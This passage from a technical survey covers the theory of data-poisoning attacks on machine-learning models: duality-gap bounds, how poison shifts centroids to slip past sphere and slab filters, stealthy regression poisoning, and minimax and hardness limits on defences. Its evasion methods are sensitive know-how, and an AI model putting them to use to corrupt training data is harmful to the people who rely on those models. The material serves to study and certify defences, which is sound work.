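Every value of U, including U*, is an upper bound on M, however poor the model. The collected points are an attack that a poisoner could carry out. M is the maximum over all attacks, so the learner's total loss after training on the clean data and these points is a lower bound on M. The difference between the two bounds is the duality gap.

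### Why the gap closes

The algorithm treats the search as a problem in online learning, where a learner picks a model in each round and only then finds out which loss function applies to it. Regret compares the learner's total loss with that of the best single model in hindsight:

Regret(T) = Σ_t f_t(w_t) − min_w Σ_t f_t(w)

In round t the loss function is f_t(w) = L_c(w) + ε ℓ(w, z_t), where z_t is the worst point for the current model w_t. Therefore f_t(w_t) equals U(w_t), which is at least U*, so the learner's average loss over the rounds is also at least U*.

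After T = εn rounds, the average loss of the best single model in hindsight is L_c(w) plus 1/n times the total loss on the collected points, minimized over w. This is also the loss of a learner that trains on the clean data and the attack, which is the lower bound on M. Subtracting it from U* shows that the duality gap is at most the average regret, Regret(T)/T.

Many online algorithms have an average regret that goes to zero when the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate local minima. The average regret of the paper's algorithm falls at least as fast as 1/√T, up to a constant, so quadrupling the number of rounds halves the guaranteed gap. Since T is also the number of poisoned points, the guarantee is best for large datasets.

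### A small case where the bound is too high

A small gap shows that the algorithm has found M. It does not show that M is close to the damage on clean data. Suppose that all clean points are at 0 and the learner estimates a single number w, with the absolute distance |w − z| as its loss. The filter accepts anything within 10 of 0, and the poisoned points number 10% of the clean ones. For any w, the worst feasible point is at a distance of 10 + |w|, so

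U(w) = |w| + 0.1 × (10 + |w|) = 1 + 1.1|w|

This is smallest at w = 0, where the upper bound is 1. For the lower bound, suppose the poisoner puts all the poison at 10. The learner then minimises |w| + 0.1 × |w − 10|. Moving w one unit from 0 towards the poison lowers the second term by 0.1 but raises the first by 1, so the learner stays at 0 and has a total loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1. Both bounds equal 1, so M = 1.

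But a model at 0 has no loss on the clean data. No attack within this budget can move it from 0, because the best w is the median and most of the points are at 0. The true damage is therefore zero, and M consists entirely of loss on the poison.

The attack that reaches M can also do less damage than another attack. With the squared distance as the loss, the learner uses the mean. Putting all the poison at 10 moves the mean to 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, which causes a clean loss of about 0.83 and a total loss of about 9.1. But M is now 10, and the attack that reaches it puts half of the poison at 10 and half at −10. The two halves cancel, so the mean stays at 0 and the clean loss is zero.

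Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, avoid this problem by maximising the clean training loss itself. Their learner has no filter and adds a penalty for large coefficients, which ensures that every poisoned dataset has exactly one best model. They can then replace the nested minimisation with an equation that sets the gradient of the training loss to zero. After some rewriting, the only difficult terms left are products of two unknowns. A solver can bound these products, then tighten the bounds by splitting their ranges into smaller pieces. On eight datasets, this gave much stronger upper bounds than a more direct formulation in the same time. Proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult, and they report that earlier work on ridge regression, a linear model with a similar penalty, solved only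 toy examples exactly.

Swapping min and max can also make the bound loose, but a result from a different problem suggests that the swap may loosen it only slightly. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) studies database indexes that fit a line to predict where a key is in a sorted list. A poor prediction makes the database search longer. The poisoner inserts keys to raise the line's squared error over all keys, including its own, so counting the loss on the poison is correct here. The paper's upper bound uses the same swap. In 3,000 test cases for which the paper also computes the optimal attack, the bound was at most 1.092 times the error that this attack caused.

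### Results with an oracle filter

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the learner an oracle filter and tested it on two sets of images. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 training images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. Dogfish has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each described by 2,048 numbers that a neural network extracted. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack they tried raised the test error above 4% on either dataset. The upper bounds were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. A bound on the hinge loss also bounds the error, because every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1.

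The bound was fairly tight on these images because, except at small budgets, the model fitted the poison almost perfectly. The poison therefore contributed little to the total loss, unlike in the small case above. The attack was also stronger than two alternatives. Moving the poisoned points by gradient steps, as Biggio and colleagues did, seemed to get stuck in local optima, and adding copies of clean points with the wrong label did too little damage. Most of the algorithm's own points ended up close together at the edge of the feasible set.

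Text was much easier to attack. IMDB has 25,000 training reviews, which are classified as positive or negative based on which of 89,527 words they contain. Adding 750 poisoned reviews (3%) raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though every poisoned review had to pass the oracle filter. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the large number of irrelevant words, which enlarge the feasible set without moving the two classes further apart. This leaves plenty of room for harmful reviews that pass the filter.

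The upper bound is less informative for text. A real document can't contain a fraction of a word, but finding the worst point under this restriction takes a great deal of computation. Steinhardt and colleagues allowed fractions when computing the upper bound, and rounded them to whole numbers for the attack on IMDB. Both shortcuts widen the gap between the bound and the attack, which was large on IMDB and on Enron, a set of 4,137 emails. The IMDB result therefore proves that the defence is weak, but doesn't establish how weak it is.

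### When the poison moves the filter

A real learner doesn't know the true centroids and has to estimate them from data that may contain poison. The poisoner can then change what the filter accepts. Steinhardt and colleagues repeated the image experiments with centroids computed from the poisoned data:

| Dataset | Centroids | Poison added | Error without poison | Highest error reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
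| MNIST-1-7 | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| MNIST-1-7 | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | True | 30% | 1% | At most 4% |
| Dogfish | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% |
| IMDB | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |

An invented example in two dimensions shows how this happens. The true centroids are at (1, 0) for the positive class and (−1, 0) for the negative class, and the classes are the same size. The poisoner adds points equal to 30% of the clean data and labels them all positive. They make up 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% of the positive class, so they pull its centroid 37.5% of the way towards themselves.

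Suppose all the poison is at (−3, 2.31), well beyond the negative class. The positive centroid moves to about (−0.5, 0.87), and the line through the two centroids, which was horizontal, turns by 60 degrees. The slab filter measures distance only along this line. Along the new line, the poison is at the same position as the positive centroid, so the filter keeps it however narrow the slab is. Along the original line, the poison would have been 4 units from the original positive centroid, which is twice the distance between the classes.

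The sphere filter fails simply because the poison pulls the centroid towards itself. The poison is 4.6 units from the true centroid but only 2.9 from the shifted one, so a filter with a radius of 3 would stop it only if centred on the true centroid. Poison that makes up 37.5% of its class can sit 1/(1 − 0.375) = 1.6 times as far from the true centroid as the filter's radius. If the poisoner adds only 5%, the poison is about 9% of the class and the factor is 1.1. This fits the results on MNIST-1-7, where the total training loss stayed at or below 0.12 with up to 5% of added poison.

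The computation also becomes harder because each poisoned point now affects whether the others pass the filter, so the poisoner may need to place points at several locations. For a support vector machine with two classes, Steinhardt and colleagues show that four locations are enough, and they search for the best four numerically. But the guarantee about the duality gap no longer holds, because it requires every mixture of two permitted attacks to be permitted too. Here, each attack shifts the filter differently, and so does their mixture, which may therefore fail even if both attacks pass.

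The method has two other limits, whichever filter is used. First, the upper bound is valid only for convex losses. With other losses, a poisoner might steer the training into a bad local minimum, where the loss is higher than M. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) is an example of later work that provides certificates for training neural networks. Second, the algorithm has to run on clean data, which the operator of a deployed system presumably doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using it at the design stage, to compare defences on known datasets. Researchers later built other attacks specifically to evade sanitisation.

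### Learning from a stream

Many systems, such as malware detectors, update the model a little after each new example instead of training once on a fixed dataset. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies filters for this setting using logistic regression. It first considers a poisoner that knows the whole stream of examples, can insert points anywhere in it, and wants the final model to match a chosen target.

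The simplest attack adds points that push the model straight towards the target. What the filter allows in that direction determines how well this works:

- If the filter accepts points in that direction right down to length zero, the attack is easy. The number of points it needs grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, so each further decimal place costs about the same number of points.
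- If no mixture of acceptable points pushes in that direction, the attack is impossible with any number of points.
- In between, the difficulty ranges from easy to impossible, depending on the exact shape of the feasible set.

A filter that only limits the length of the input always makes the attack easy, because it accepts short inputs in every direction. The slab filter was the strongest in the experiments and could make the attack impossible while keeping 70% to 80% of the clean examples. However, Wang and colleagues set their filters using clean data that the poisoner could not tamper with, so their tests did not expose the slab filter to the rotation that made it fail on MNIST-1-7.

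They then considered a weaker poisoner that sees only the past, can add points only at set times, and wants the model to make mistakes throughout the stream. Its success depends on how hard the task is to learn, as two constructed cases show. Both use a filter that accepts any input of length at most 1, and both have one poisoned point for every ten clean ones. In the easy task, the input is either 1 or −1 and the label is its sign. The poisoner cannot cause errors on more than 10% of the clean examples. The hard task has 10,000 dimensions, and each clean example lies on only one of the axes. The poisoner can make the model misclassify at least half of the first million clean examples with a probability above 99%. This is because each clean example corrects the model along only one axis, while a poisoned point can push the model slightly the wrong way along all 10,000.

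Tests on real data followed the same pattern, with 10% of each stream poisoned. Errors were lowest on a breast cancer dataset with nine features and highest on IMDB, where the attack could cause more errors than there were poisoned points. Filters that kept 70% or 90% of the examples mostly did best. Stricter filters removed so much clean data that learning slowed, and looser ones let the poison work quickly.

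### Poison that looks like noise

A filter for outliers assumes that poison lies unusually far from the clean data. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, tested what happens when it does not. In regression, the model predicts a number, such as the interest rate on a loan. Their poisoner solves a bilevel problem with two aims:

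maximise α × (loss on clean validation data) − (1 − α) × (risk of detection)

With α = 1 the poisoner cares only about damage, and smaller values make it more careful to avoid detection. To measure the risk of detection, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues take the regression line for the clean data and shift it up and down by one standard deviation of the clean errors. The risk is the product of the poison's average squared distances to the two shifted lines, so it is lowest when all the points in a batch are on the same shifted line. Each point then looks like ordinary noise, but together they pull the model to one side.

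Several standard defences did badly against this attack. One of them, TRIM, repeatedly fits a model and keeps the points with the smallest errors. When there is enough poison near the clean data, the fitted line moves towards it, and some genuine points then have larger errors than the poison. TRIM removes those genuine points, which makes the model worse. In tests on four datasets, most defences gave a higher error than no defence when the poisoner was very cautious (α = 0.1). Without any defence, however, the cautious attacks did less damage than the aggressive ones.

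Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that estimates how uncertain the model is about each prediction and rejects points outside a range around that prediction. Poison that doesn't fit the clean data increases the uncertainty, so the range widens and the filter removes fewer genuine points. Unlike TRIM, BayesClean doesn't require the defender to know how much poison there is. It did better than most other defences when poison made up more than about 20% to 30% of the training set, including against cautious attacks.

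These results are all lower bounds on the worst case, because the poisoner designed its points against an undefended model and did not know which defence the learner would use. TRIM's failures are convincing, since a better-informed poisoner could do at least as much damage. BayesClean's success is less certain, since a poisoner that knows its rule might find points that exploit the wider range.

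### A long sequence of tasks

In continual learning, one model learns a series of tasks, each with its own dataset, and usually cannot go back to earlier data. A poisoner can attack at every task. In *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Hu and Duan (2026) model this as a zero-sum game repeated at each task. The poisoner chooses how to disturb the new data, and the learner chooses how strongly to hold the model near its previous state. The learner succeeds if the model's excess loss over the best possible model goes to zero as the number of tasks, T, grows.

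Hu and Duan classify attacks by how many tasks they affect, how strong they are and whether they shift the average of the data. They call an attack bounded if its strength grows more slowly than T.

| Poisoned tasks | Strength of each attack | Shifts the average? | Can the learner succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee possible |
| A constant share | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee possible |
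| A fixed number | Unbounded | Yes or no | Yes |
| A constant share | Bounded | No | Yes |

A one-dimensional case proves the negative results. The learner estimates a number w* and gets one noisy observation of it per task. Each new estimate is a weighted average of the old one, with weight c_t, and the new observation, with weight 1 − c_t. If the poisoner adds the same amount Δ to every observation, the expected error after T tasks is

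Δ + (c_1 × c_2 × … × c_T) × (w_0 − w* − Δ)

where w_0 is the starting value. If the product of the weights goes to zero, the estimate settles at w* + Δ. If the product does not go to zero, the learner never fully forgets its starting value, so it fails even without an attack.

Random poison with an average of zero can also prevent the learner from succeeding if it is strong enough. If the learner forgets its starting value, the weights on the T observations add up to about 1, so their squares add up to at least about 1/T. Poison whose variance grows in proportion to T then adds an error that doesn't disappear as T grows.

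The poisoner in this proof corrupts every task, a budget of 100%. The argument also works for smaller budgets if the learner fixes its weights in advance and the poisoner knows them. With a budget of 10%, for example, the poisoner can shift the tenth of the observations with the largest weights by Δ. Those observations have at least a tenth of the total weight, so this leaves an error of at least about Δ/10.

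If the poisoner attacks only a fixed number of tasks, the learner can try to detect them and undo the damage. A sudden change in the model may come from a poisoned task or from a clean task that corrects earlier poison, so it is not enough evidence of an attack. Hu and Duan combine the last two changes into a score that cancels the influence of everything before them. If the score is too high, the learner discards both updates. For linear regression with poisoned labels, if enough of the tasks are informative, the excess loss is then at most proportional to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned tasks and T is the total number of tasks. Doubling the number of poisoned tasks therefore requires four times as many tasks overall for the same guarantee. In tests on two standard image datasets, with ten of 100 tasks poisoned, the method detected all the attacks. On one dataset, CIFAR-100, accuracy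 stayed close to its level without an attack.

Detection is no use when nearly every task contains poison, because the learner would discard almost everything. For bounded attacks that do not shift the average, Hu and Duan instead have the learner constrain the model more strongly in the directions where poison would do the most harm. In a simplified linear case, they prove a better bound on the excess loss than for an earlier method that ignores the poisoner. But this guarantee requires the poison to average out to zero, and a poisoner has no reason to meet that condition. The guarantee no longer holds once the poison shifts the average in a constant share of the tasks, even if each attack is small.

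## What is the least damage any learner can guarantee?

The worst case for one defence does not show whether a better defence exists. A limit that applies to every learner, however much computing time it has, must come from the data alone. Such a limit arises when the poisoner can make two different truths produce the same data, because then no learner can tell which is correct.

### Two truths with the same data

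Suppose a spam filter has to choose between two rules that disagree only about one company's newsletters. Rule A labels them spam, rule B labels them legitimate, and one of the rules labels every email correctly. Under malicious noise with a budget of 10%, the poisoner can replace about 100 of 1,000 training emails, chosen at random, and about 900 stay clean. If the newsletters make up 11.1% of all email, about 100 of the clean emails are newsletters with the correct label. The poisoner replaces its 100 emails with newsletters that have the wrong label.

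The learner then has 100 newsletters marked as spam and 100 marked as legitimate, and it would have the same data if the other rule were right. A larger sample doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. Whichever label the learner chooses for newsletters is wrong under one of the two rules, and under that rule the learner's error is 11.1%.

In general, let ρ be the share of newsletters in all email. Correctly labelled newsletters make up (1 − η)ρ of the training data and wrongly labelled ones make up η, so the two shares are equal when ρ = η/(1 − η). A learner that outputs a deterministic rule, one that always gives the same input the same label, cannot reliably keep its error below η/(1 − η). The poisoner did not need to see the sample, so the limit also holds in Huber's model.

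Under nasty noise the limit is 2η, or 20% for the same budget. Newsletters can now make up 20% of all email, because the poisoner can pick 100 of the 200 newsletters in the sample and flip their labels. Each flip removes a correct label and adds a wrong one. Under malicious noise, the poisoner mainly adds wrong labels, because most of the emails it overwrites were not newsletters.

Blanc and colleagues credit the first limit to Kearns and Li and the second to Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, who introduced nasty noise in 2002. Both limits apply to any class containing two rules that agree on one input and disagree on another, which includes every class with at least three rules.

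A learner can do better by guessing, but only when the data leave both rules possible. If it tosses a fair coin for each newsletter, it gets half of them wrong on average, whichever rule is correct. The correct rule contradicts no more examples than the poisoner controls, about 100 in this case, so the learner can reject any rule that contradicts clearly more. If newsletters are common enough, the learner will reject the wrong rule this way. If it rejects neither rule, newsletters are rare enough that the average damage from guessing is at most half the earlier limit.

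| Budget | Malicious noise, fixed label | Malicious noise, guessing | Nasty noise, fixed label | Nasty noise, guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 20% | 10% |
| 25% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 50% | 25% |

A learner that tosses one coin and gives all newsletters the same label has the same average error, but it gets every newsletter wrong in half of its runs. The limits for a fixed label therefore concern the error a learner can guarantee in nearly every run, while the minimax value V(η) averages over runs.

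### Searching for the best fit

Best-fit search picks the rule that contradicts the fewest training examples. Given unlimited time, it reaches both fixed-label limits, apart from sampling error. Suppose the class contains the correct rule and the poisoner has corrupted 100 of 1,000 examples. The correct rule contradicts at most those 100, so the rule that best-fit search picks also contradicts at most 100.

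Under malicious noise, the chosen rule is therefore wrong on at most 100 of the 900 clean examples, or 11.1%. The 900 are a fair sample of the population, because chance decided which examples stayed clean. Under nasty noise they may not be, so we have to count errors on all 1,000 original examples. The rule is wrong on at most 100 of the examples that survive and at most all 100 that the poisoner replaced, for a total of at most 200, or 20%.

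These figures are errors on the sample. The test error is close to them only if the class of rules is not too rich for the amount of data, since a very rich class can overfit. The usual measure of richness is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class shatters, which means that for every way of labelling those inputs, the class has a rule that produces those labels.

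For example, some rules call a number positive if it is above a cutoff. A single number can get either label, depending on the cutoff. But no cutoff makes the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger one negative, so these rules have a VC dimension of 1. Linear classifiers with m features have a VC dimension of m + 1.

For a class of VC dimension d and a sample of n examples, the gap between sample error and test error is typically at most of order √(d/n) for all rules in the class at once. The VC dimension therefore affects how much data the learner needs, but not the limits η/(1 − η) and 2η. A class with infinite VC dimension is not learnable even without poison.

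The same counting works if no rule in the class is perfect. Let OPT be the test error of the best rule. A nasty poisoner can raise the share of examples that contradict this rule by at most η, and can lower the share for another rule by at most η. The rule that best fits the poisoned data therefore has error at most OPT + 2η, plus the sampling error. This guarantee makes best-fit search a useful benchmark for other learners.

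### How far can poison move a mean?

The sphere and slab filters need the average of each class, and poison can shift those averages. In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017) study how well any learner can estimate a mean from poisoned data. In their game, Alice receives a set of clean points and adds her own points until hers make up a share η of the total. Bob sees the combined set without knowing which points Alice added, and estimates the mean of the clean ones.

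Bob cannot limit his error without some assumption about the clean points, because a distant cluster could be either Alice's work or a real part of the population. Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the clean points are resilient, meaning that deleting any small share of them barely moves their mean. Let σ(δ) be the farthest that deleting a share of at most δ can move the mean.

Suppose Bob has 1,000 points and 100 of them are Alice's. He looks for any 900 points that are as resilient as he assumes the clean set to be, and reports their mean. At least one such group exists, the clean set itself. Bob may find a different one, but each group leaves out only 100 points, so the two share at least 800. Deleting at most 100 of the 900 points in either group, a share of 1/9, leaves exactly the shared points. Their mean is therefore within σ(1/9) of the mean of each group, and the two group means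 are at most 2σ(1/9) apart. For any η below one half, Bob's error is at most

2σ( η/(1 − η) )

The newsletter argument also gives a lower bound on the error. If the data contain two equally resilient groups with different means, either could be the clean set, so any estimate could be off by at least half the distance between the means.

σ depends on how spread out the clean points are. If their standard deviation is at most s in every direction, deleting a share δ moves the mean by at most s√(δ/(1 − δ)). Bob's error is then at most 0.71s for a budget of 10% and 0.20s for 1%. The plain mean's error has no such limit. Thinner tails reduce Bob's maximum error further because there are fewer extreme points whose deletion would matter. If the k-th moments are bounded, which limits how often extreme values occur, the error is of order η^(1−1/k), which is √η for k = 2 and approaches η as k grows.

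These bounds don't grow with the number of features. A simpler assumption, that all clean points lie within some diameter, gives an error bound of order η times the diameter, which does grow with the number of features. For example, opposite corners of a 10,000-dimensional cube with side 1 are 100 apart, so with a budget of 10% this bound is of order 10. But a population spread evenly over the corners has a standard deviation of only 0.5 in every direction, so the resilience bound is 0.35.

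Bob has some chance of limiting his error even if Alice controls most of the data. If she controls half of the points, she can add a shifted copy of the clean set, and Bob can only guess which copy is real, so he is right half the time. If only a share α is clean, he can cover the data with about 2/α nearly disjoint resilient groups and pick one at random. His error is then at most (16/α)σ(α/4) with probability at least α/2. For α = 10%, he picks from about 20 groups and has at least a 5% chance of meeting this bound.

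### When the poisoner knows the test input

An indiscriminate poisoner has to choose one corrupted dataset for all test inputs. A targeted poisoner can choose a different one for each. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, formalise this by changing the order of the maximum and the average:

- Indiscriminate: max_{S'} E_x[ loss of A(S') on x ]
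- Targeted: E_x[ max_{S'} loss of A(S') on x ]

Here x is a random test input with its correct label, and S' is any dataset the poisoner can produce within its budget. With the 0-or-1 loss and a deterministic learner, the targeted quantity is the share of test inputs that the learner gets wrong for at least one choice of S'. This share is never smaller than the indiscriminate quantity.

A targeted poisoner can cause much more damage than an indiscriminate one. Suppose ten companies each send newsletters that make up 2% of all email, and a nasty poisoner has a budget of 1%. An indiscriminate poisoner can reverse half of the labels for one company, so the learner has to guess on 2% of all email and is wrong on 1%. A targeted poisoner sees which company sent the test email and uses its whole budget on that company. The learner then has to guess on test emails from any of the ten companies, which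 make up 20% of all email, and it is wrong on 10%.

The damage is ten times as large because the rules can label each of the ten companies independently, so the class shatters ten inputs and its VC dimension is at least 10. Under targeted poisoning, the VC dimension therefore affects the error as well as the amount of data the learner needs.

#### Budgets that shrink as the data grow

Gao and colleagues show that every learnable class stays learnable if the poisoned share of the sample approaches zero as the sample grows. One of their learners trains on only √(n/b) randomly chosen examples, where n is the sample size and b is the number of poisoned examples. With a million examples and 100 poisoned ones, it trains on 100, and the chance that any of them is poisoned is at most 1%. As n/b grows, the subsample gets larger and this chance gets smaller.

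The method fails if the poisoner knows which examples the learner will draw. For that case, Gao and colleagues split the data into blocks, train a model on each, and take a majority vote. If the learner assigns examples to blocks by their content, reordering the data makes no difference, and a poisoned example can affect only one model. The vote also gives a certificate. If 80 of 100 models agree, the poisoner has to change at least 30 of them to produce a tie.

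In tests of several kinds of model on real datasets, those with higher ordinary accuracy, such as convolutional neural networks, were often more vulnerable to targeted poisoning. This may be because complex models fit individual training examples more closely, which makes it easier for a poisoner to cause an error on a chosen input.

#### Budgets that are a fixed share

If the poisoner controls a fixed share η of the data, the error need not go to zero. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the class contains a perfect rule, the best achievable error is of order ηd, where d is the VC dimension of the class. The paper's learner guarantees an error of at most 42ηd. For any learner, there is a distribution on which the error is at least ηd/32 or 1%, whichever is smaller.

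Their learner uses the same idea of blocks and voting, with the block size matched to the budget. With 100,000 examples and a budget of 0.1%, it makes 700 blocks of about 143 examples. The poisoner can corrupt 100 examples, so it reaches at most 100 blocks, a seventh of the total. The proof has three steps:

1. There is a known algorithm whose average error on k clean examples is at most d/(k + 1). A block has at least 1/(7η) examples, so the average error of its model is at most 7ηd.
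2. If the average share of wrong models is at most 7ηd, the chance that a sixth or more of them are wrong is at most 6 × 7ηd = 42ηd.
3. Otherwise, fewer than a sixth are wrong on clean data. The poisoner can change at most another sixth (the proof allows for rounding), so fewer than a third are wrong and the vote is correct.

Larger blocks would give better models but fewer votes, so each poisoned example would have more influence.

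The proof of the lower bound resembles the example with ten companies. It uses d inputs that the class shatters and gives each of them except one a probability of η/2. Each of these rare inputs often appears few enough times in the sample that the poisoner can relabel every copy. The labels of the other inputs carry no information about its correct label, so the learner can only guess.

For η = 0.1% and d = 10, the two bounds are 42% and 0.03%, so they show how the damage grows with the budget and the class but give little idea of its size in a particular case. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants. Their bound also applies when the learner can output a vote that is not in the class. If it has to output a single linear classifier, the bound they prove rises to 20ηd³, and they leave open whether so large an increase is necessary.

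The worst distribution may also be unusually vulnerable to poisoning. Gao and colleagues study linear classifiers through the origin when the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. The poisoner needs a budget of order 1/√d to prevent a learner from finding a good classifier in this setting, but only order 1/d under the worst distribution. With 10,000 dimensions, these budgets are about 1% and 0.01%, ignoring constants.

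### The coin game

The results are very different when even the best rule makes mistakes, which learning theorists call the agnostic setting. Hanneke and colleagues reduce it to a game about a single input whose label is random:

1. The poisoner picks a coin that lands heads with probability p.
2. Chance produces n + 1 tosses. The first n are the training data, and the last is the one to predict.
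3. The poisoner sees all the tosses and changes up to ηn of the training tosses.
4. The learner sees the corrupted training tosses and predicts the last one.

Without poison, the best prediction is the more likely side, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). This probability is called OPT, and the excess error is the learner's error minus OPT.

Suppose a learner sees 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and predicts that the next toss will match the more common outcome. The number of heads is usually within 100 of 5,000. If the next toss will be heads, a poisoner who knows this and has a budget of 1% can change up to 100 heads to tails, which almost always puts tails ahead. The learner is then wrong about 98% of the time, compared with 50% without poison. With a million tosses, a budget of 0.1% has about the same effect, because chance differences between heads and tails shrink as a share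 of the data.

Every deterministic learner has this weakness. It must predict tails when all the tosses are tails and heads when all are heads, or it would fail on a coin that always lands the same way. As p goes from 0 to 1, the probability that the learner predicts heads therefore changes continuously from 0 to 1, so at some p it is one half. An inequality proved by Michel Talagrand implies that, at this p, changing about √(n ln 2n) tosses is almost always enough to produce either prediction. For 10,000 tosses this is about 315, or 3%. The poisoner can therefore push the error close to 100% by changing a fraction of the tosses that shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

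With a larger budget, the poisoner can do this to a coin that is easier to predict. If the learner follows the majority, the poisoner could pick a coin that lands heads 40% of the time, change 10% of the tosses to make it look fair, and change a few more to reverse the prediction. The learner would almost always be wrong, although always predicting tails would be wrong only 40% of the time.

Deterministic learners can still do well if some rule is nearly perfect. Hanneke and colleagues show that the voting method has error of at most a constant multiple of OPT, plus a term of order dη. The coin game implies that the constant must be at least 2.

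#### What randomness adds

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that a randomised learner avoids this failure. In the coin game, it can draw about 1/η training tosses at random and predict the more common outcome among them. Suppose the poisoner's budget is 1% and the learner draws 101 of the 10,000 tosses. On average, the poisoner has changed only one of the tosses drawn. That toss can change the prediction only if the other 100 are evenly split, which happens about 8% of the time. The learner is therefore wrong about 58% of the time instead of 98%.

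The excess error of this method is of order √η, and no learner can improve on that order. To see why, keep the budget at 1% and compare a coin that lands heads 40% of the time with one that does so 60% of the time. Suppose the learner's excess error without poison is below 4 percentage points on both:

- On the 40% coin, predicting heads is wrong 60% of the time and predicting tails 40%, a difference of 20 points. The learner must therefore predict heads less than 20% of the time. By the same reasoning, it predicts heads more than 80% of the time on the 60% coin.
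- Between the two coins, the probability of predicting heads rises by more than 60 points. If we divide the range into ten steps of 2 points each, at least one step has a rise of more than 6 points.
- The poisoner picks the coin in the middle of that step. It makes the coin look one point less likely to land heads if the last toss is heads, and one point more likely if it is tails. This causes an excess error of at least 3 points.

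For a general class of VC dimension d, the game has d coins, and each supplies about 1/d of the training tosses. The poisoner uses its whole budget on the coin the learner must predict, so it controls about a fraction dη of that coin's tosses. The excess error is therefore of order √(dη), up to a logarithmic factor. More data doesn't remove the lower bound, because for every learner there is one fixed distribution on which the excess error is this large at infinitely many sample sizes.

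Chornomaz and colleagues reach this rate with a randomized version of best-fit search. For a class of k rules, the learner picks rule h with probability proportional to exp(−t L(h)), where L(h) is the share of training examples that h contradicts. Poison changes each L(h) by at most η, so it changes the probability of each rule by at most a factor of e^(2tη). Raising t favours rules that fit the data better but gives the poison more influence over the choice. With t = √(ln k/η), the error from poison and the error from picking imperfect rules are both of order √(η ln k). For infinite classes, the learner first uses a small random part of the data to make a finite list of candidate rules.

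The explicit bounds are again loose. The upper bound is 36√(ηd) ln(e/(ηd)), which is below 100% only if ηd is less than about four in a million, and the lower bound is √(ηd)/36. The rate still shows how much the poisoner gains by knowing the test input, since best-fit search limits the excess error from indiscriminate poisoning to 2η for any d.

### Which randomness must stay hidden?

When the class contains a perfect rule, the learner doesn't need to make random choices that are hidden from the poisoner. The voting method of Hanneke and colleagues is deterministic, and their lower bound also covers randomised learners, so randomness could reduce the error by at most a constant factor.

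The learner in the coin game has to keep its draw secret, because a poisoner who knows which 101 tosses it will draw can change 100 of them and decide the prediction. But Chornomaz and colleagues show that a learner can reveal its random number if it uses the number differently. From the data it receives, the new learner computes a, the probability that the old learner would predict heads. It then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if r is at most a.

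Suppose the last toss is heads, a is 0.50 on the clean data, and the poisoner can lower it to 0.42. If r is at most 0.42, the learner predicts heads whatever the poisoner does, but if r is higher, the poisoner can cause an error. So the poisoner succeeds 58% of the time even if it knows r, which is the same rate as against the old learner when the draw is secret. The construction works for any randomised learner and any class of rules with two labels.

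However, r must be independent of the population. If the poisoner can choose p after seeing r, the learner is in effect deterministic, and the poisoner can again find a coin on which the learner is almost always wrong. The learner therefore has to hide r from anyone who can still influence the choice of population, but not from someone who can only corrupt the sample.

The guarantee also assumes that the test input is drawn at random from the population. The targeted rates are averages over such draws, so the guarantee doesn't hold for every individual input. A spammer who wants to get one particular advertisement through can word it so unusually that the budget is enough to corrupt every training email that resembles it.

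## Why can a good defence be too expensive to compute?

Best-fit search keeps the error close to the lowest level that poisoned data allow, but it has to compare every rule in the class, and there are usually far too many. For linear classifiers, the number grows rapidly with the number of features. These classifiers give each feature a weight and choose the label by whether the weighted sum passes a cutoff. Learning theorists call them halfspaces because the cutoff divides the input space in half. With 1,000 training examples and two features, halfspaces can split the examples in about a million ways, which a computer can check quickly. With ten features there are about 5 × 10^23 ways, and with 100 features more than 10^139.

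Estimating a mean runs into the same problem. In the game between Alice and Bob, Bob looks for 900 resilient points among 1,000, and there are about 6 × 10^139 groups of 900 to try. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) describes this as a general tension in robust statistics. In one dimension, the median is both robust and quick to compute. The Tukey median extends it to many dimensions by choosing the point deepest in the data, so that every halfspace containing it also contains many data points. It is also robust, but hard to compute. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues point out in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) that similar hardness results cover essentially all the older robust estimators.

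An algorithm may not need to check every candidate, even when there are a huge number of them. If some halfspace fits all the training examples, linear programming finds one in polynomial time. Efficient algorithms also exist when random noise flips each label with the same probability below one half, but the problem becomes hard when a poisoner chooses which labels to flip.

### A few wrong labels are enough

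Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006), in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, proved that for any constant ε > 0, even if some halfspace correctly labels a share 1 − ε of the examples, it is NP-hard to find one that correctly labels a share ½ + ε. With ε = 1%, for example, some halfspace fits 99% of the examples, but no efficient learner can always find one that fits 51%, unless P = NP. Getting 50% is trivial, because the learner can draw any boundary and swap the two labels if it is wrong more often than right. Guruswami and Raghavendra independently proved the result the same year, even for features that take only two values.

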